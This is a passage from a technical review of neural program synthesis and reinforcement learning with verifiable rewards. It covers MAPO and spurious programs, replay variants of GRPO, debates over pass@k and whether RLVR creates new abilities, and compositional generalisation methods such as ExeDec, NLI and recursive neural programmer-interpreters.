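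This experiment also doesn't test the network on new tasks. Each task has its own network, and the result is the best program found during training. Abolafia and colleagues suggest that the method amounts to hill climbing, in which the queue saves progress and the network proposes changes. Their results show that a store of good programs makes this kind of search more reliable, but they give no evidence that what the network learned on one task would help it with the next, which is the question MAPO's test tables address.

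### Spurious programs in the buffer

A memory makes forgetting less likely, but it also preserves mistakes. In *Learning to Generalize from Sparse and Underspecified Rewards*, Agarwal, Liang and colleagues (2019) measured the harm these mistakes cause in a setting where they knew which stored trajectories were wrong. An agent receives directions through a small maze with traps but cannot see the maze. It earns a reward of 1 if it reaches the goal. To make the task harder, the directions are in reverse order, so "Left Up Right" means right, up, left.

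Agarwal and colleagues trained agents with MAPO on fixed buffers of paths, so the results did not depend on exploration. An agent whose buffer held only the intended path for each maze solved 92.6% of new mazes. When the buffer also held paths that reach the goal without following the directions, the figure fell to 69.8%. Both agents solved nearly 100% of the training mazes. Accidental and intended paths received the same reward, so the reward did not reflect this difference in generalisation.

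Their remedy is an auxiliary reward that ranks the successful programs. It has the form

R′(a) = (φ · f(a, x)) R(a),

where f(a, x) is a list of measurable features of the program a and the question x, and φ contains a weight for each feature. A program that returns the wrong answer still gets 0. For questions about tables, the features include how many of the names and numbers in the question the program uses, whether its columns match words in the question, and how many lines it has.

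Nobody labels programs as spurious, so the weights have to be learned from another signal. Agarwal and colleagues assume that a policy trained on spurious programs will do worse on other questions. Their main method, Meta Reward-Learning (MeRL), updates the policy once using the current auxiliary reward. It then measures the probability that the updated policy gives to successful programs for separate validation questions, and changes φ in the direction that would have raised this probability. A slower alternative, BoRL, trains a policy with each setting of φ it tries and uses the results to choose the next one.

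MeRL raised accuracy on new mazes from 69.8% to 74.5%, recovering about a fifth of the accuracy lost to the accidental paths. Accuracy was 83.0% on the validation mazes, which were used in setting the weights, so some of the apparent gain there came from overfitting.

Agarwal and colleagues also changed how the buffer fills. They found that iterative maximum likelihood discovers more successful programs than MAPO does, especially on WikiSQL. This fits the calculation with two programs, in which equal weights would move each program towards half of the probability, while MAPO concentrates it on the more probable one. Equal weights help to find programs, although they are bad for choosing among them. MAPOX, a variant of MAPO, therefore collects programs with both methods and then runs MAPO on the combined buffer. In the tests on table questions, MeRL starts from this larger buffer.

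| Method | WikiTableQuestions, test (%) | WikiSQL, test (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MAPO | 42.9 | 72.4 |
| MAPOX (fuller buffer) | 43.3 | 74.2 |
| BoRL (fuller buffer, learned reward) | 43.8 | 74.2 |
| MeRL (fuller buffer, learned reward) | 44.1 | 74.8 |

These results are averages over five runs. On WikiSQL, the fuller buffer accounts for 1.8 of the 2.4 points gained. On WikiTableQuestions, where programs are more complex, the learned reward accounts for 0.8 of the 1.2 points gained. With an ensemble of ten on WikiTableQuestions, the gain shrinks to 0.6 points, as MeRL scores 46.9% and MAPO scores 46.3%.

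Accuracy may understate the improvement, because it gives spurious programs full credit. One test question was which tree in India is the most dense. MAPO's program selected the densest tree in the whole table, which happened to grow in India, while MeRL's program first filtered for Indian trees. Another question was how many languages have at least 20,000 speakers. MAPO's program counted only those with more than 20,000, while MeRL's also included those with exactly 20,000. Both models received full marks on both questions. These are selected examples, so they do not show how often MeRL removes such errors.

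The learned weights favoured programs that use more of the names in the question and have fewer lines. On its own, a preference for short programs can favour spurious ones, as in the yellow-hat example, but rewarding the use of names from the question works against this tendency.

### Where the benchmarks stand now

General language models have since overtaken all these scores on WikiTableQuestions. Jiang, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Accurate Table Question Answering with Accessible LLMs*, reached 75.8% on the test set with the open-weight model DeepSeek-V3. In their system, Orchestra, one copy of the model selects what to look up, another writes the SQL or Python, and a third gives the final answer. In June 2026, *MoCA-Agent* (2026) reported 81.4% with Qwen3.6-27B, a much smaller open model, slightly above an earlier 80.8% with GPT-4. WikiSQL is less prominent in this newer work; Jiang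 and colleagues used TabFact and TableBench alongside WikiTableQuestions.

The comparison with MAPO does not isolate the effect of the training method, because DeepSeek-V3 has 671 billion parameters and had learned from a vast amount of text before it received any question from the benchmark. When Jiang and colleagues asked it to reason step by step, without running any code, it answered 63.5% of the questions correctly, well above MAPO's ensemble. Orchestra raised that score by 12.3 points with no training on the benchmark and no buffer of successful programs. Its prompts use the same five worked examples from the training set for every question.

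## Does training on stored successes let language models solve problems they could not solve before?

Many developers of language models now use reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which resembles MAPO's training. An automatic check gives each of the model's answers a reward of 1 or 0. The check runs the program against tests for a coding problem, and compares the final answer with a known one for a mathematics problem. A trajectory here includes the model's written reasoning as well as its answer.

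MAPO's policy had to learn to write programs from nothing, whereas RLVR starts from a base model already trained on a vast amount of text and code, which can solve some of the problems before RLVR begins. A higher score afterwards may mean the model can solve new problems, or only that it now reliably finds solutions it used to find one time in fifty.

### Comparing answers within a group

The usual algorithm is group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the DeepSeekMath project introduced in 2024. The model answers the same problem several times, and GRPO compares each score with the group's average. Answer i, with score r_i, receives the advantage

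A_i = (r_i − mean(r)) / std(r),

where mean(r) and std(r) are the mean and standard deviation of the group's scores. Training raises the probability of answers with a positive advantage and lowers that of answers with a negative one. If one answer in 16 is correct, its advantage is 3.87, and each wrong answer gets −0.26.

Suppose the model solves a problem only 1% of the time. The chance that a group of 16 answers includes a success is 1 − 0.99¹⁶, or about 15%. In the other 85% of groups, every score is 0, so every advantage is 0 and the group gives no gradient. A group of 16 correct answers gives no gradient either, because its scores are also all equal. When a group does include a success, standard GRPO uses it for one update and then discards it.

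Even with plenty of successes, GRPO's gradient differs from the gradient of expected reward that MAPO estimates. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of the group's scores. For a large group with scores of 0 and 1, this multiplies a problem's gradient by 1/√(p(1 − p)), where p is the success rate. The factor is about 10 when p is 1% and 2 when p is 50%, so GRPO gives extra weight to hard problems if the group contains a success.

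### Adding stored successes to the group

*RLEP* (Zhang, Fu and colleagues, 2025) adds successes from an earlier run to each group of answers used in training. The researchers first train a model with a version of GRPO, have it answer each question 64 times and store the correct answers. They then start again from the original model, with 16 fresh answers and 2 stored ones in each group. If all the fresh answers are wrong, each stored answer gets an advantage of 2.83 and each fresh one gets −0.35, so the group still gives a gradient.

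On AIME 2024, an American school mathematics contest, the new run matched the ordinary run's best accuracy after 135 steps instead of 380. But the 135 steps exclude the 400 steps of the earlier run that supplied the stored answers. Replaying wrong answers as well had no measurable benefit, which Zhang and colleagues attribute to the great variety of possible mistakes.

RLEP's update is biased because it always includes two stored successes. At a success rate of 1%, 18 fresh answers would contain only 0.18 successes on average. The bias from MAPO's clipping fades during training, but RLEP continues to include two stored answers throughout.

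Zhan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *ExGRPO*, point out another omission in RLEP, which treats stored answers like fresh ones even though they come from an older policy. An unbiased estimate has to weight each stored answer by its probability under the current policy divided by its probability under the policy that generated it. ExGRPO includes this ratio, token by token, and replays answers more selectively.

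ExGRPO sorts the stored problems by the share of recent answers that were correct. It removes problems that the model solved every time and favours those with a success rate near 50%. In a preliminary experiment, training only on problems of medium difficulty had worked better than training only on easy or hard ones. For each problem it selects, ExGRPO reuses the stored correct answer with the lowest entropy, meaning the one for which the current model's next-token predictions are least spread out. It trains the model on that answer together with seven newly generated ones.

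Low entropy is preferred because a correct answer can follow from bad reasoning, much as a spurious program can return the right value. When Zhan and colleagues had another language model judge the reasoning behind correct answers, the reasoning it judged sound tended to have lower entropy. They also saw a model start putting invalid code blocks into its answers to mathematics problems, and traced this to high-entropy successes in the buffer.

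But always replaying confident answers discourages exploration, so ExGRPO replaces the ratio x with x/(x + 0.1). A token that is now a hundredth as probable as when the model wrote it counts for 0.09 instead of 0.01. This deliberately brings back some bias. The ratio also doesn't correct for storing only successes and picking the most confident of them.

The method only slightly favours problems of medium difficulty. The published formula gives a problem with a success rate near zero 88% of the weight of one with a 50% success rate. When Zhan and colleagues raised this to 95%, average mathematics accuracy fell by about two points. Such a small change in sampling is unlikely to matter that much, so part of the drop is probably random variation between runs. The method's three-point lead over ordinary training on the same model may also be partly random. Its benefit is clearer on Meta's Llama-3.1-8B,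 which seldom solved the training problems. Ordinary training collapsed on this model, but replaying its early lucky successes kept training stable.

### Keeping rare answers available

Training repeatedly on the same successes can narrow a model to one way of solving a problem. The method in *DyJR* (2026) uses replay to counteract this. It keeps successes from the last eight training steps but gives them no further reward. Instead, it adds a penalty when the current model's probability for a stored token drifts away from its probability at the time of writing. If u is the ratio of the new probability to the old one, the penalty is

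f(u) = u ln u − (u + 1) ln((u + 1)/2).

The penalty is 0 when u = 1 and rises to 0.69 as u approaches 0, so it penalises the model for abandoning a solution that recently worked. The buffer gives a biased estimate, as *DyJR* acknowledges, because it contains only successes and fills first from the problems that the model solves most often.

The effect on diversity is large. On 50 mathematics problems with 16 answers each, the base model used at least two strategies on 78% of the problems. The figure was 12% after GRPO and 58% after DyJR. A language model sorted the answers by strategy, and wrong answers counted too.

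Results also depend on which successes the buffer stores. In one mathematics comparison, replay with the probability ratio scored 30.1% when the buffer accepted successes only from problems the model solved every time, barely above GRPO's 29.8%. Also accepting successes from harder problems raised the score to 32.6%, and replacing the reward for stored answers with the penalty gave 34.1%. Most of these scores come from single runs, but they are consistent with the MAPO experiments, where a well-filled buffer contributed more than the exact objective.

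Plyusov, Gorbatovski and colleagues (2026), in *F-GRPO*, do without a buffer. They show how a group can teach the model something while missing a rare correct answer. Let μ be the model's success rate on a problem and τ the part of it that comes from an unusual solution. A group of N answers has mixed scores but lacks the unusual solution with probability

(1 − τ)^N − (μ − τ)^N − (1 − μ)^N.

With μ = 0.5 and τ = 0.02, the chance that the model trains on common solutions without the unusual one is 48% for a group of 2, 84% for a group of 8 and 52% for a group of 32. Groups of 2 often have equal scores, which leave the model unchanged, and groups of 32 are more likely to include the unusual solution. Groups of intermediate size often train the model on the common solutions alone. This makes those solutions more probable and can make the unusual one less probable, since all probabilities add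 up to 1.

F-GRPO therefore multiplies the advantages in a group by (1 − X/N)^γ, where X is the number of correct answers out of N and γ is usually 0.5. The factor is 0.35 when 7 of 8 answers are correct and 0.94 when 1 of 8 is, so the model learns less from problems it already solves easily. F-GRPO has no old answers to correct for, but it too departs from the gradient of expected reward, because it changes how much each problem counts. It also does not help with a problem that none of the fresh answers solves.

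The table compares each method with ordinary group-relative training. Scores are percentages for single attempts unless marked pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds.

| Method | Model | Training tasks | Held-out results, ordinary training → method |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLEP | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | mathematics | AIME 2024: 38.2 → 39.9; AIME 2025: 19.8 → 22.3; AMC 2023: 77.0 → 82.2 |
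| ExGRPO | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | mathematics | six mathematics tests: 45.3 → 48.3; three general tests: 56.4 → 58.3 |
| DyJR | Qwen3-4B-Base | mathematics | six mathematics tests: 29.8 → 34.1 |
| DyJR | Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | SQL queries | BIRD: 59.4 → 62.7; Spider: 72.5 → 77.5 |
| DyJR | Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | contest programming | LiveCodeBench, pass@16: 30.9 → 31.8; CodeContests, pass@16: 25.5 → 27.2 |
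| F-GRPO | Qwen2.5-7B | mathematics | six mathematics tests: 37.3 → 38.6; pass@256: 64.1 → 70.3 |

RLEP's AIME figures are the best values each run reached during training, which overstates the performance of both runs. ExGRPO's gains are larger, averaging 3.5 points on mathematics and 7.6 on general tests across five Qwen and Llama models, but these averages include the Llama model on which ordinary training collapsed. Plyusov and colleagues also tested two other models on mathematics and a fourth on logic puzzles, and pass@256 improved each time.

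Only DyJR has results on code. Its gains are substantial on SQL but under two points on contest programming, and all of them come from single runs. *DyJR* also tests RLEP and ExGRPO, which scored 31.8% and 32.6% on the same six mathematics tests as DyJR, but it does not include them in the SQL or programming comparisons. The evidence for using replay in general-purpose code therefore comes mostly from mathematics.

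### What the base model could already do

None of these gains shows that a model can solve problems it could not solve before. Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* by giving base models and their RLVR-trained versions many attempts at each problem. The trained models did better with one attempt, but with tens or hundreds of attempts the base models caught up and usually overtook them.

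An invented example shows how this can happen. The base model solves each of two problems 2% of the time. Training raises the rate to 90% on one problem and lowers it to zero on the other, so the average success rate with a single attempt rises from 2% to 45%. With 256 attempts at each problem, the base model almost always solves both, while the trained model can solve only one.

Yue and colleagues found the same pattern in code. One of their models, Code-R1, was trained for 832 steps on 12,000 programming problems, starting from a version of Qwen2.5-7B that could already follow instructions. They tested both models on LiveCodeBench, a collection of recent contest problems. Among the problems numbered 400 to 450, the starting model solved 23 at least once and the trained model solved 20. Both solved 19 of the same problems, so the trained model solved only one that the starting model had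 not. With a limited number of attempts, a few of these differences could be due to chance, but the results show little sign of new abilities.

In Yue and colleagues' mathematics experiments, longer training further narrowed the range of problems the model could solve. Before training, Qwen2.5-7B had a pass@1 of 10.2% and a pass@256 of 69.1% on held-out problems. After 150 steps of GRPO, pass@1 had risen to 25.1% and pass@256 had fallen slightly to 68.3%. After 450 steps, pass@1 was 28.3% and pass@256 was 63.9%. They also report that the base model gives a fairly high probability to the trained model's answers, though they checked only two problems.

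Pass@k counts lucky answers as correct, so a model that guesses small whole numbers will often look capable when given 256 guesses. To check for this, Yue and colleagues read the reasoning behind correct answers to the hardest questions in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The base model had at least one correct line of reasoning for 24 of the 25 such questions it answered, and the trained model had one for 23 of 25. On harder contest problems, the figures were 5 of 6 for the base model and 4 of 6 for the trained model. These samples are small, but they suggest that luck explains little of the base model's success.

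For code, Yue and colleagues argue that passing every test by guesswork is nearly impossible. Whether that is true depends on how thorough the tests are. Some of the programs that Abolafia and colleagues found passed by accident, and a base model with hundreds of attempts has more chances to produce such a program.

Training on stored successes did let a model solve new problems when the successes came from a stronger model. Yue and colleagues examined a 7-billion-parameter model trained on reasoning written by DeepSeek-R1, a much larger model. The trained model solved more mathematics problems than its base model at every number of attempts tested. A model trained only on its own successes does not have a stronger model's solutions to learn from.

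### How far the result depends on the training

Results from 2026 suggest that the base model does not always lead at large k. Plyusov and colleagues measured a pass@256 of 70.5% on mathematics for base Qwen2.5-7B. GRPO with groups of 8 lowered this to 64.1%, and F-GRPO restored it to 70.3%. But GRPO with groups of 2 reached 75.0%, and CISPO, a related algorithm, reached 76.8% with the F-GRPO weighting. Both beat the base model, although it might catch up with more than 256 attempts. On tests of other skills, such as following instructions and solving logic puzzles, the base model still led, with 70.7% against 68.3% for the best trained version.

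When Plyusov and colleagues trained models on mazes with only one accepted path each, pass@k could still fall during training. Losing alternative solutions therefore can't fully explain the loss of coverage. The models must have become less able to solve some mazes while improving on others.

*LUMOS* (October 2026) compares RLVR on coding problems with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model directly on example answers. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, the two methods did about equally well with one attempt, but supervised fine-tuning did better than RLVR as the number of attempts grew. On MBPP, a set of 500 similar problems, RLVR had no consistent advantage. The comparison gives no sign that RLVR is better than supervised fine-tuning at widening the range of coding problems a model can solve, though it does not settle whether RLVR can enable a model to solve problems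 that its base model could not.

### Problems that the base model never solves

Other researchers hold that longer training on suitable tasks can produce new procedures. In *RL Grokking Recipe*, Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) cite an experiment called ProRL, in which prolonged training improved a model on letter puzzles that its base model did poorly on. They note that much of the evidence for this view comes from large, mixed training sets, which make it hard to tell what caused an improvement. Their own experiments use families of generated programming problems to control exactly what the model trains on.

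One set of families comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 computer game about sorting robots by the coloured tape they carry. Sun and colleagues invented a small DSL for it, so the model cannot have memorised solutions in that language. A program is a network of nodes. A "puller" node removes the colour at the front of the tape and routes the robot according to that colour, and a "painter" node adds a colour at the end. In the HAS family, the program must accept tapes that contain a given pattern, such as green, green, red, blue, blue.

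The base model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct, solved none of the 100 test problems in 128 attempts each. GRPO with a reward of 1 for passing every test and 0 otherwise made no progress, because every program in every group scored 0. Sun and colleagues then gave partial credit equal to the share of tests passed. A program that passes six tests out of ten scores more than one that passes four, so the group provides a gradient even if no program is correct. Progress levelled off after about 100 steps, with well under 1% of programs passing every test. The researchers then switched back to the all-or-nothing reward. The success rate stayed below 1% for roughly 450 more steps, then rose abruptly, and the trained model eventually solved the whole test set.

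Sun and colleagues also tried replay, adding as many as three recent successes on a problem whenever it came up again. The abrupt rise came earlier, but training then converged more slowly, probably because the stored answers came from older versions of the model. Replay can therefore speed up learning once the model has had a success, but it cannot produce the first one, which became possible here through training with partial credit.

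Whether the model learned something new depends partly on what counts as new. The base model failed in all 12,800 attempts, so its average success rate is probably below 0.03%, but it may not be zero. Training generates 768 programs per step, or about 346,000 over 450 steps. A solution that the partly trained model finds once in 50,000 attempts would turn up about seven times, and training could then amplify it. The process may therefore be a long search followed by the same sharpening that Yue and colleagues describe. Even so, the model went from failing every time to solving the whole family, which is more than making occasional successes frequent. This result does not contradict Yue and colleagues' measurements, which concern training with all-or-nothing rewards, mostly on problems that the base model sometimes solves.

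The recipe failed on PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family, where partial credit rose a little and then stalled, and no program ever passed all the tests. For HAS, training on easier families first could replace partial credit, but only if they were closely related to it. An intermediate family about matching colour patterns led to near-complete success, but one of similar difficulty that treats the colours as binary digits and compares numbers did not.

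Sun and colleagues tested how far learned skills carry over by training the same base model on 6,000 problems that require a program to simulate bouncing balls. The problems came from six families, each with its own complication, such as a rotating container or gravity. The trained model solved 70–85% of new problems at the training difficulty and 50–75% at the next level up, but under 10% at the hardest level tested. On problems that combined two complications that had appeared only separately in training, it solved 60–70%, compared with almost none before training. It still solved almost no problems that required a different approach, such as simulating a ball whose starting position makes it repeat the same path forever.

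## Can a synthesiser combine known parts into programs unlike its training programs?

In the bouncing-ball experiments, a model trained on one complication at a time solved most problems that combined two. Nobody has catalogued the code in the base model's training data, so it is hard to say how new those combinations were. Shi and colleagues avoided this problem in their out-of-distribution tests by generating all the training programs themselves.

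### Five kinds of withheld combination

Shi and colleagues ran their five tests in two DSLs. One is the list language in which a three-line program squares and sorts a list. In the other, programs edit strings by joining pieces end to end, such as a word from the input followed by a full stop.

The programs in the table are invented but follow the rules of the list tests. "Running total" stands for the operation Scanl1 with addition, which replaces each element with the sum of all elements up to that point, so 5, −2, 1 becomes 5, 3, 4. Scanl1 can also compute a running difference, product, minimum or maximum.

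| Test | A training program | A test program |
|---|---|---|
| Longer programs | sort, reverse | sort, running total, keep positives, add 1 to each, reverse |
| New mixture of concepts | sort, reverse; or keep positives, running total | keep positives, sort |
| New order of concepts | sort, running total | running total, sort |
| Known operation in new compositions | running total on its own; or sort, reverse | reverse, running total |
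| Untrained function of a known operation | running minimum | running maximum |

In the length test for lists, training programs have one to four lines and test programs have five. For strings, training programs have up to six pieces and test programs have seven to ten. The "concepts" in the second and third tests are two groups of operations. For lists, one group contains sorting, reversing, summing and similar operations, and the other contains filtering, counting and the running operations. In the fourth test, Scanl1 appears during training only in one-line programs, which make up a quarter of the training set. In the last test, the model trains on running minimums and differences but must produce running totals, products and maximums. It can draw on other operations that use addition or the maximum, such as one that combines two lists element by element.

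A model can sometimes solve a test task without writing the kind of program withheld from its training. Suppose it has only seen programs that sort first. "Keep positives, sort" would be new to it, but "sort, keep positives" returns the same list, so the model could solve the task without learning anything new. For the list tests, Shi and colleagues therefore searched through all programs up to a maximum length and accepted a task only if all of its shortest solutions were of the withheld kind. A solution of the familiar kind may still exist, but it would have to be longer.

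*Compositional Generalization and Decomposition in Neural Program Synthesis* (Shi, Hong and colleagues, 2022) applied an earlier version, with seven tests, to strings and simple English commands. Three tests concerned length. In the hardest of these, the model trained only on programs with a single part and then had to write longer ones. Shi and colleagues did not expect a neural model to do well on this test without further examples, because single-part programs never show how parts fit together.

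### Predicting the result before the code

A standard synthesiser writes the whole program from the examples. ExeDec, the method of Shi and colleagues, predicts what each line should produce before writing it. It uses two Transformers, the type of network behind current language models. The subgoal model predicts the next intermediate result for each example. The synthesiser model then writes a line of code that should turn the current inputs into those results. The interpreter runs the line, ExeDec adds the actual results to the inputs, and the cycle repeats until the results match the required outputs.

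One test task gives three examples of what the program should return. Given the list [5, −2, 1] and the number 2, it should return [3, 5]; given [7, 1, 5, −2] and 4, it should return [7, 8, 11, 13]; and given [8, −4, −1, 7] and 3, it should return [3, 4, 8]. ExeDec solved the task in three steps.

| Step | Predicted result, first example | Predicted result, third example | Line written |
|---|---|---|---|
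| 1 | 5, 3, 4 | 8, 4, 3, 10 | running total of the list |
| 2 | 5, 3 | 8, 4, 3 | take as many elements as the number says |
| 3 | 3, 5 | 3, 4, 8 | sort |

In the string language, ExeDec instead removes the part of the output it has already produced. If "TURING, Alan" should become "Alan.Turing" and the first line produces "Alan", the remaining lines must produce ".Turing".

The three-step task mixes the two groups of operations, which training had kept apart. A Transformer that wrote the whole program at once began correctly with the running total, then continued with other operations from the same group and failed. A version of the step-by-step method without predicted results, which chose each line directly from the examples and the results so far, also failed. After its correct first line, it kept to the same group until its seventh line caused an error. When Shi and colleagues supplied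 the running totals as the input, all three methods solved the rest, so the two that had failed could take elements and sort them. They seem to have learned to stay within a group, and the original list next to its running totals was enough to trigger this.

ExeDec splits information between two models, which makes it harder for either to learn which operations usually appear together. The subgoal model never receives code, and the synthesiser model never receives the final output or the earlier lines.

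The next table gives the percentage of tasks solved, averaged over five training runs. Each method kept up to ten candidates during its search.

| Method | Strings, familiar programs | Strings, five tests | Lists, familiar programs | Lists, five tests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole program at once | 90.9 | 42.4 | 53.6 | 5.7 |
| Step by step, no predicted results | 94.9 | 80.2 | 64.7 | 18.1 |
| ExeDec | 95.5 | 87.0 | 61.2 | 23.1 |

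The methods perform fairly similarly on familiar programs, but on the five tests ExeDec solved twice as many string tasks as direct synthesis and four times as many list tasks. Most of this gain comes from writing and running the program one line at a time, which accounts for 37.8 of the 44.6 points on strings and 12.4 of the 17.4 on lists. Predicting each line's result before writing it adds the rest. A smaller version of ExeDec, with about as many parameters in total as the direct synthesiser, still scored 85.9% on strings and 21.4% on lists, so the extra parameters in ExeDec's second network do not explain the gain.

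The advantage on lists also depends on having several attempts. With a single candidate, ExeDec solved 8.4% of the list tasks in the five tests, compared with 4.9% for direct synthesis. It did worse than direct synthesis on familiar programs, solving 39.1% compared with 50.7%.

Even with ten candidates, ExeDec fails on three quarters of the list tasks that need a new combination. Choosing the intermediate result appears to be harder than writing the line that produces it. In the test with a new order of concepts, the subgoal model's first prediction matched the reference solution only 16.4% of the time, while the synthesiser model wrote a correct line for 77.8% of the reference subgoals. The 16.4% figure understates the subgoal model's performance, since a different intermediate result can also lead to a solution. In the test of untrained functions, the synthesiser model got only 60.0% of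 its lines right, because the unfamiliar part lies inside a single line and dividing the program into lines does not remove it.

The method also needs training data that shows the correct intermediate steps of each program. Researchers get these steps without extra work when they generate programs in a small DSL, but the steps are much harder to collect for real software.

### The same tests with a language model

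Shi and colleagues repeated the tests with PaLM 2 Unicorn, a Google language model from 2023. They could not control what it had learned in pretraining, so they controlled the prompt. The prompt described a made-up Python library containing the DSL's operations and gave four solved examples, chosen to leave out a combination that the test program needed. No program had more than three lines.

The model did badly even on list tasks that needed no new combination of parts. It solved 23 of 200 when it wrote the whole program at once, and 36 with an ExeDec-style prompt, which had it predict each result before writing that line of code. On the five tests that needed new combinations, it solved an average of 2.4 out of 200 with the first method and 6.0 with the second. When Shi and colleagues replaced nearly all of the library with ordinary Python expressions, such as a list comprehension that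 squares each number, the model with the ExeDec-style prompt solved 46 tasks without a new combination and an average of 8.4 on the five tests. Five attempts per task raised the average on the five tests to 16.2, or 8%.

The gain from ordinary Python suggests that the model relied on forms of code in its pretraining data. But the experiment is weak evidence about current systems, because the model is three years old and the tasks lacked the descriptions in words that most people use to specify a program. A more durable finding is that predicting an intermediate result before writing the code helped both a pretrained model and small networks trained from scratch, though new combinations remained much harder than familiar ones for both.

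### Learning the parts as well

Both versions of ExeDec start from operations that people designed. *Gradient-Based Program Synthesis with Neurally Interpreted Languages* (Macfarlane, Bonnet and colleagues, 2026) introduced the Neural Language Interpreter (NLI), which has to develop its own operations. Its training data contain only input-output pairs, with no programs or intermediate steps.

NLI has a vocabulary of 512 tokens that mean nothing at the start of training. One network, the inductor, reads the example pairs and proposes a short sequence of these tokens as the program. Another, the executor, applies the program to an input one token at a time, updating the current list at each step, so a longer program gets more steps of computation. The same executor network handles every step. A skip token leaves the list unchanged, which allows programs shorter than the maximum.

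In training, the inductor infers a program from all but one of the pairs. The executor runs it on the input of the remaining pair, and both networks are adjusted to reduce the error in the predicted output. A small penalty on the number of different tokens used encourages the networks to reuse the same few operations.

Choosing a token is a discrete decision, and a gradient cannot pass through it. NLI therefore works with mixtures of tokens. The inductor gives each of the 512 tokens a score, and the scores l at position t become the weights

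z_t = softmax((l_t + g_t)/τ),

where softmax turns a list of numbers into positive weights that add up to 1, g_t is random noise, and τ is a temperature. Without the noise, two tokens with scores of 2 and 1 would share the weight 53 to 47 at a temperature of 8, and 88 to 12 at 0.5. Training starts at 8 and moves gradually down to 0.5, so vague mixtures turn into near-definite choices. Lowering the temperature too quickly ruins the result. When Macfarlane and colleagues lowered it over 1,000 training batches instead of 10,000 or more, accuracy was zero even on familiar tasks.

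Since every step is smooth, the system can also improve a program at test time. It looks for the embedding e, the vector from which the inductor computes the token scores, that makes the given examples most probable:

e* = argmax Σ log p(y_j | x_j, z(e)).

Here x_j and y_j are the input and output of example j, and z(e) is the program that e produces. The full objective also averages over the random noise. The search starts from 1,024 random variations on the inductor's first guess and takes 100 gradient steps from each. It changes only the program and keeps the networks' trained weights fixed.

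Macfarlane and colleagues first tested NLI on sequences of 20 elements. In the shift-length test, the training programs move every element one to five places to the left, and elements that fall off the front return at the end. The test programs move them six to ten places. In the second test, the training shifts are longer (seven to nine places) than the test shifts (one to three). In the third, the training programs cover more than 20 single operations, such as reversing a sequence or adding 2 to each element, and the test programs combine two or more.

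Every method scored at least 95% on new examples of the familiar programs, and most scored 100%. The table shows accuracy on the unfamiliar ones.

| Method | Longer shifts (%) | Shorter shifts (%) | Combined operations (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| In-context learning | 0 | 0 | 13 |
| Latent program network, with gradient search | 3 | 0 | 29 |
| NLI, first guess | 0 | 0 | 17 |
| NLI, sampled guesses | 10 | 0 | 23 |
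| NLI, gradient search | 99 | 100 | 91 |

In-context learning here means that a Transformer reads the examples and predicts the new output directly. A latent program network also searches at test time, but it represents the whole program as one continuous vector.

NLI's inductor generalises no better than its rivals, as the first guesses show. It learned to recognise the shifts in its training set, none of which was longer than five places. The search, however, was able to build a shift of eight places from tokens the model had already learned. In one trained model, token 231 moves the sequence one place and token 476 moves it two, and the search used token 231 four times and token 476 twice.

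Search is not enough without suitable parts, as the latent program network's 3% shows. Macfarlane and colleagues removed components of NLI one at a time. Average accuracy on the unfamiliar programs fell from 97% to between 1% and 5% when they removed the executor's step-by-step operation or either network's discrete representations. A version of the latent program network with discrete tokens but no step-by-step executor reached only 20% on combined operations, even with search.

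These are very small problems. A sequence of 20 elements has only 19 different shifts, and a conventional program could try them all in an instant. About 20 known operations make some 400 ordered pairs, which are also trivial to enumerate. NLI's search on combined operations used 8,192 starting points with 100 gradient steps each, or 819,200 steps for one task. The result is interesting because NLI was not given the operations, but it does not yet show that the method scales to harder problems. Macfarlane and colleagues name the computation needed for the search as the method's main bottleneck.

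They also ran the five list tests of Shi and colleagues, training NLI on 11.6 million newly generated tasks because the original training data are not public. NLI clearly outperformed direct synthesis and roughly matched ExeDec, without being given any programs. ExeDec solved only 23.1% of these tasks on average, so both methods left most of them unsolved. NLI did better than the latent program network on longer programs and new mixtures of concepts, but worse on a new order of concepts and on untrained functions. The near-perfect scores on shifts therefore do not carry over to a richer set of operations.

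NLI's language also lacks many features that programmers use. Its tokens cannot take parameters, so no single token can mean "add k" for any k, and its programs cannot branch. A finished program is a sequence of token weights that only NLI's own executor can run, so a user cannot read it as they could a program in a DSL.

### Why repeating one step can be enough

NLI can run longer programs because its executor repeats the same step. In *Making Neural Programming Architectures Generalize via Recursion*, Cai, Shin and Song (2017) had earlier used a stricter form of repetition to prove that a trained network would be correct on inputs of any length. They worked with the neural programmer-interpreter, a network that carries out an algorithm by calling small named procedures. To add two numbers, for instance, it calls one procedure to add the current column and another to move one column to the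 left.

In the original design, one long call handles all the columns, and the network's internal state changes throughout, so on a longer number the network can reach states that never occurred in training. Cai and colleagues changed the training data so that the addition procedure adds one column, moves left and then calls itself. Each new call resets the network's state to zero, so the network handles column 5,000 exactly as it handles column 2.

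A proof is possible because each call has a fixed number of steps and covers only a limited number of situations. When the program adds two numbers, one call involves the current column and the next. These columns contain four digits, which allow 10,000 combinations, or 20,000 with an incoming carry, apart from special cases where a number ends. Cai and colleagues list every valid sequence of observations that a call can receive and check that the network responds to each as the correct algorithm would. If it passes, every longer sum is a chain of calls that they have already checked.

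The difference is clearest in bubble sort, which repeatedly swaps neighbouring elements that are in the wrong order. Cai and colleagues trained both versions on 100 worked executions, using lists of at most two elements. The ordinary version sorted 6.7% of three-element lists and no eight-element lists. The recursive version sorted every list they tried, including those with 90 elements. For quicksort, the recursive version trained on four executions on five-element lists and then sorted every test list of up to 70 elements, while the ordinary one began to fail at 11 elements.

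Recursion was not always necessary for good test results. On addition, both versions were correct up to 5,000 digits, but only the recursive one was proved correct. The proof required far more help than a synthesiser normally has. The training data showed every step of the algorithm, including where it should call itself, and the check needed a correct program to compare against. So the network learned to execute a known algorithm reliably, and did not have to find one. The method also requires a short list of possible observations, which is unrealistic for photographs or speech.

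A loop can give a program the same benefit without a special network. In *Learning to Synthesize Programs as Interpretable and Generalizable Policies*, Trivedi, Zhang and colleagues (2021) compared two kinds of controller for an agent in a grid world, programs and neural networks. The agent can move, turn, and pick up or put down markers, and it can sense whether the squares around it are clear. The programs can use loops and conditions, such as "while the front is clear, move".

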